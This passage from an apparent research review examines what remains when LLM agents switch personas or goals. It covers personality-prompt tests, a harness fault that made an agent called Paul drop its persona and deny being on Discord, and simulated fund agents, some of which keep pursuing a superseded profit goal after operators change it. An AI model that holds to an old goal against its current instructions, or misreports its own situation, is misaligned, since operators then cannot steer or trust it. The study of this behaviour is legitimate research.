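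| New trait | No personality prompt | Trait set alone | Trait set after its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low openness | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| High extraversion | 3.38 | 5.00 | 3.88 |
| Low extraversion | 3.38 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| High conscientiousness | 3.33 | 4.56 | 4.89 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3.33 | 1.22 | 1.56 |
| High neuroticism | 2.88 | 4.50 | 4.38 |
| Low neuroticism | 2.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
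| Low agreeableness | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

The second prompt worked in all eight cases, but in five the new trait was weaker than when the researchers set it alone. The gap was large only for low openness and high extraversion. For high neuroticism, it amounts to one point on one of eight questions. Low extraversion and low neuroticism were as strong as when set alone, and the model rated itself as more conscientious if it had first been prompted to be careless. All of these scores are consistent with a single pass through the questionnaire, so the small gaps may be due to chance.

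Jia and colleagues attribute the weakening to the earlier personality. However, in both of the large cases the old trait and the model's usual score lie in the same direction, so a new trait that was weaker for any other reason would produce the same numbers. They did not try a neutral conversation before the second prompt, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Length alone is an unlikely cause, because the first personality lasted only one round. But the first prompt stayed in the input beside the second, so the model had two contradictory descriptions to follow, and the old instruction may have mattered more than the old behaviour.

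The researchers also tested the model on questions about images, including those in HallusionBench, which checks whether a model's answers depend on the image. The model scored 40.6 with no personality prompt, 23.9 with low extraversion and 14.1 with high extraversion. After a switch from low to high, it scored 29.9, which is better than with either trait alone. This can be explained by the new trait having less effect than usual, but not by a mixture of the old and new traits.

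Other results on the same test fit residue from the old character better. In all ten switches, the score moved toward the old trait's score, and in five this took it further from the model's usual score. But those five changes were small, at most 3.7 points, and a longer, more confusing prompt might have lowered accuracy by that much anyway.

None of this involves a character making choices. The model's reports about its personality may not match its behavior, as with the simulated students with ADHD.

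### The agent that stopped being Paul

A different kind of switch happened by accident in February 2026. An assistant named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, talked with its user on the chat service Discord. Between conversations, a program sent it automatic messages called heartbeats, which told it to check whether anything needed attention. After a series of these, the user greeted it as usual. The agent referred to Paul as someone else and claimed it could not send messages on Discord. When the user replied "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", it went back to talking normally.

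Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first hypothesized that the repetitive heartbeats had caused the failure by gradually displacing the persona. But the agent never failed in 46 attempts to reproduce the incident with the persona in the system prompt, including a word-for-word replay.

This happened because the software added Paul's persona to the system prompt when it started a session, but not when it resumed one. In a logged test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history stayed intact. The remaining system prompt was the standard one for the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. The harness's own assistant is called Claude, so the software had in effect switched the agent from Paul to Claude without any notice.

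Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault on purpose. Each session started with the persona in place and continued with 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, followed by a human greeting. In 40 sessions, the persona was in the system prompt only on the first turn. These are the numbers of sessions, out of ten, with each kind of failure:

| Heartbeats | Used the heartbeat reply to answer a person | Denied being on the channel | Treated Paul as someone else | Any failure |
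|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 15 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Of the 40 sessions, 37 failed in some way, and in 31 the agent treated Paul as someone else. None of the 20 control sessions, which kept the persona in the system prompt on every turn, failed. More heartbeats didn't make failure more likely, but they changed its form. After one heartbeat, half of the agents answered the greeting with only the standard acknowledgement. After fifteen, none did, and they explained instead that the message was not for them.

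Replies that contain only the acknowledgement are easy to miss in practice, because the software that delivered Paul's messages removed the acknowledgement before sending a reply and sent nothing if no other text was left. In 9 of the 37 failed sessions, the user would have received no answer.

The fault removed the persona, the heartbeat instructions and a note about Discord, so an agent that denies being on Discord may just lack the note. When Fraile Navarro restored the missing text for the greeting, all ten agents tested answered as Paul, and so did another ten that got the text without the explicit note about Discord. In five further sessions, the persona was present, then absent, then present again within the same conversation. All five agents treated Paul as a third person while the persona was absent and spoke as him once it returned. But the heartbeat instructions returned with the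 persona, so their contribution is unknown.

### When the conversation keeps the character going

The character sometimes persisted after the agent lost the system prompt. In another experiment, just before the persona disappeared, the agent had a conversation with a person instead of a heartbeat, and the conversation was full of Paul's personality. On the next turn, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else.

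Shanahan and colleagues' account, in which a model continues whatever text it has, predicts this result. It explains the heartbeat sessions less well. Those sessions also began with an exchange full of Paul's personality, but a single automatic message was enough to remove that personality. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's position relative to its default depends mostly on the latest message. But a heartbeat is both automatic and empty of personality, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. A dull message from a person might have had the same effect.

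A rich conversation may also only delay the loss, as earlier scenes did for characters without personas in Zhang and colleagues' story worlds. The experiment on Paul covered only the first turn after the persona disappeared.

These results have the opposite meaning for someone who wants a switch. A designer who replaces a thief with a king wants the agent to refer to the thief as someone else, as it did after the heartbeats, rather than continue as the thief, as it did after the rich conversation. A good, long performance as the thief may therefore be the hardest starting point for a switch. Paul's case doesn't settle this, because the new prompt was a general one for an assistant. A vivid description of a king might have overridden the conversation.

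### Who is speaking?

Fraile Navarro distinguishes between representing an identity and enacting it. An agent represents an identity when it has information about it, so that it can say who Paul is and what he does. It enacts the identity when it says "I" as Paul. The failed agents still represented Paul. Many could name him and identify him as the person the user wanted to talk to, but they didn't treat the user's words as addressed to them.

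After switching from thief to king, the agent should act only as the king. But it should still represent the thief instead of deleting everything about that character, because the king may need to know who took the silver.

An agent can seem to recover from a failure without returning to its persona. After each failure, Fraile Navarro sent the same correction the original user had sent. Only 13 of 37 agents returned to ordinary conversation, and the others tended to treat the correction as part of someone else's chat too. In a follow-up, agents that had apparently recovered were asked who the user was talking to. Only one of 18 answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that had kept the Paul persona throughout did so.

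These figures come from a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro devised after seeing the replies. Under the planned scheme, scorers had disagreed about replies that mentioned both names, such as one from an agent that called itself Paul and described Opus 4.5 as the underlying model. Depending on the scorer, between 6 and 17 of the 17 control agents counted as Paul. Under the new scheme, scorers judge which name the agent gives as its own and which it treats as a label or as software, and three models used as scorers agreed on every reply. The planned scheme also produced a large gap, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17, so the change affects the exact figures more than the conclusion.

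Another experiment left Paul's name out of the greeting. Ten agents without the persona then had no name to contradict, and none of them treated Paul as someone else. All ten seemed fine, but when asked directly, they all said they were Claude. The 20 successes after a rich conversation are therefore harder to interpret, because an agent that doesn't treat Paul as someone else may still not be speaking as him.

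The experiments cover only Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, in a single harness. The experiments also define enactment by what an agent calls itself, which, like an answer in an interview, is weak evidence of how it behaves. An agent could call itself Claude and still have Paul's habits, or call itself Paul without having any of them.

### Traders who change their minds

The best evidence on actions comes from agents that switch goals rather than characters. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent in the system prompt to maximise profits and let it trade for 15 steps. They then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising carbon emissions, kept the history, and let the same agent trade for ten more steps. In the policy formula, this changes the motivation m but keeps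 the persona of a fund manager.

Each stock suited one goal or the other, so the holdings show which goal the agent is following:

D = 0.5 − 0.5 (M₁ − M₂) / M

M₁ is the money in stocks that suit the old goal, M₂ is the money in stocks that suit the new one, and M is the total budget. An agent with 5 per cent of its budget in profitable stocks and 95 per cent in green ones has a D of 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.95) = 0.95. Menon and colleagues counted an agent as having switched if its average D over the last ten steps was above 0.8.

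The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, but when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before acting, it usually switched. Agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely, unlike the model in the personality experiment, whose new traits were sometimes half as strong as usual.

The old trades may not be the only reason that some agents failed. Throughout the second phase, they received news and investor messages that favored profits, the old goal, and nothing in the conversation indicated that the system prompt had changed. After 15 steps of profitable trading, with investors demanding more, an agent could easily miss the new instruction.

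An earlier experiment in the same simulated fund included a condition close to the neutral history h₀. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told agents in advance to pursue profits for a while and then return to reducing emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents kept pursuing profits afterwards, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly did so even after 64 steps. To test whether length alone was responsible, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. In nearly every case, the agents then followed the right goal much more closely, so their earlier actions had affected them more than the time since their instructions.

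The more likely explanation is that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions. When Arike and colleagues replaced those actions with nonsense, the agents failed to trade properly more often as the number of nonsense examples grew. The models that did worst in this test also tended to be those that had kept pursuing profits, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and all four models are now old.

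The agents were also better at changing their next actions than at undoing earlier ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku put nearly all its new money into green stocks but failed to sell many of its old holdings. Menon and colleagues saw the same thing when newer models took over a fund from GPT-4o-mini. A role-playing agent that switches from thief to king might likewise stop stealing at once but keep the stolen purse. Whether the king should return it depends on the story. If the king and the thief are different people, the game should probably have moved the purse when it changed the character.

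### Four ways to make the switch

A program can change an agent's character by starting a fresh context, replacing the system prompt, giving an instruction in the dialogue, or changing a learned component such as a soft prompt. They differ mainly in how much of the old character stays in the input:

| Method | What stays in the input | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Nothing | Whether one persona gives the same answers in a new session |
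| Replaced system prompt | The old character's words and actions | Loss and return of one persona; reversal of a goal, with trades logged |
| Instruction in the dialogue | The old words and actions, and often the old description | Personality questionnaires and image tests; ratings of dialogue |
| Learned prompt or adapter | Everything except the old component, unless the program clears the history | Ratings of dialogue with adapters; whole games with soft prompts, actions logged |

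Nothing of the old character remains in a fresh context unless the agent has a separate memory or its weights have changed. But a fresh context does not ensure that the new character comes out the same each time. *PICon* (2026) asked persona agents the same basic questions in a new session and scored how well their answers agreed, from 0 to 1. A system called DeepPersona scored 0.92, the commercial service Character.ai 0.55, and a system called Consistent LLM 0.31. When the researchers removed the randomness from the models' choice of words but shuffled the questions, Consistent LLM's score fell to 0.15.

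Instructing the model in the dialogue to switch characters is the easiest method for a user, but it leaves the most of the old character in place. When Yu and colleagues had agents change character every round, a prompted model that also looked up passages about the new character scored about 0.4 points lower than one given only instructions, so the extra information did not offset the old character's influence. The researchers attribute both scores to the dialogue history, but they did not test the same characters without that history.

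Announcing the change clearly may help a little. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined unrelated conversations and asked ten models to spot each change of subject and list any earlier turns that were still relevant. At each change, the correct list was empty. On chats between people with assigned personas, GPT-4o-mini was best at spotting the changes but listed at least one irrelevant turn every time. A phrase that signalled the change reduced this error for o3, a reasoning model, from 31 to 18 per cent of changes. The models were labelling conversations rather than playing characters, but the result suggests that an agent can recognise a switch and still use the old character's material. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) proposes that an agent should itself announce any change of role and how long it will last, which would suit an assistant better than a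 character in the middle of a scene.

Learned components have been tested the least for what remains after a switch. Cui and colleagues' thespian agent kept one character for the whole of each game. Yu and colleagues' adapters did switch within a conversation, but they barely outperformed a single shared adapter. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) shows that changing adapters during a task is at least practical. Its agent, which could choose its own adapter as it worked, passed 116 of 200 tasks, compared with 64 for the base model. However, its adapters held skills rather than characters, and it matters little if some skill remains after a switch.

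Another method changes the model's activations instead of its input. Before each reply, *PERSONA* (2026) predicts how far to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits, then adds the corresponding vectors to the activations. This adjusts one character's manner to the situation, so a calm character can become more anxious in a crisis. If the method were used to replace the character altogether, the old character's lines would still be in the conversation.

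Games in which roles change during play may be a poor test of what remains of the old character. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, players' cards can change hands, so a villager may become a werewolf, but a new card changes a player's side without supplying a new personality. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) includes a transcript in which a player whose card has moved says it is confused about its role. This may be the correct response, because the rules often keep such changes secret from the players concerned.

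A text game such as LIGHT would allow a more direct test, because it has thieves and kings and records what they take. In separate runs for each of the four switching methods, an agent could play the thief for twenty turns, become the king, and then be left alone in a room with silver. Other agents would play the king in the same room after a neutral history of the same length. In the experiments on Paul, one heartbeat was enough to change which character the agent spoke as, so it may be worth adding a condition in which the last turn before the switch is uneventful.
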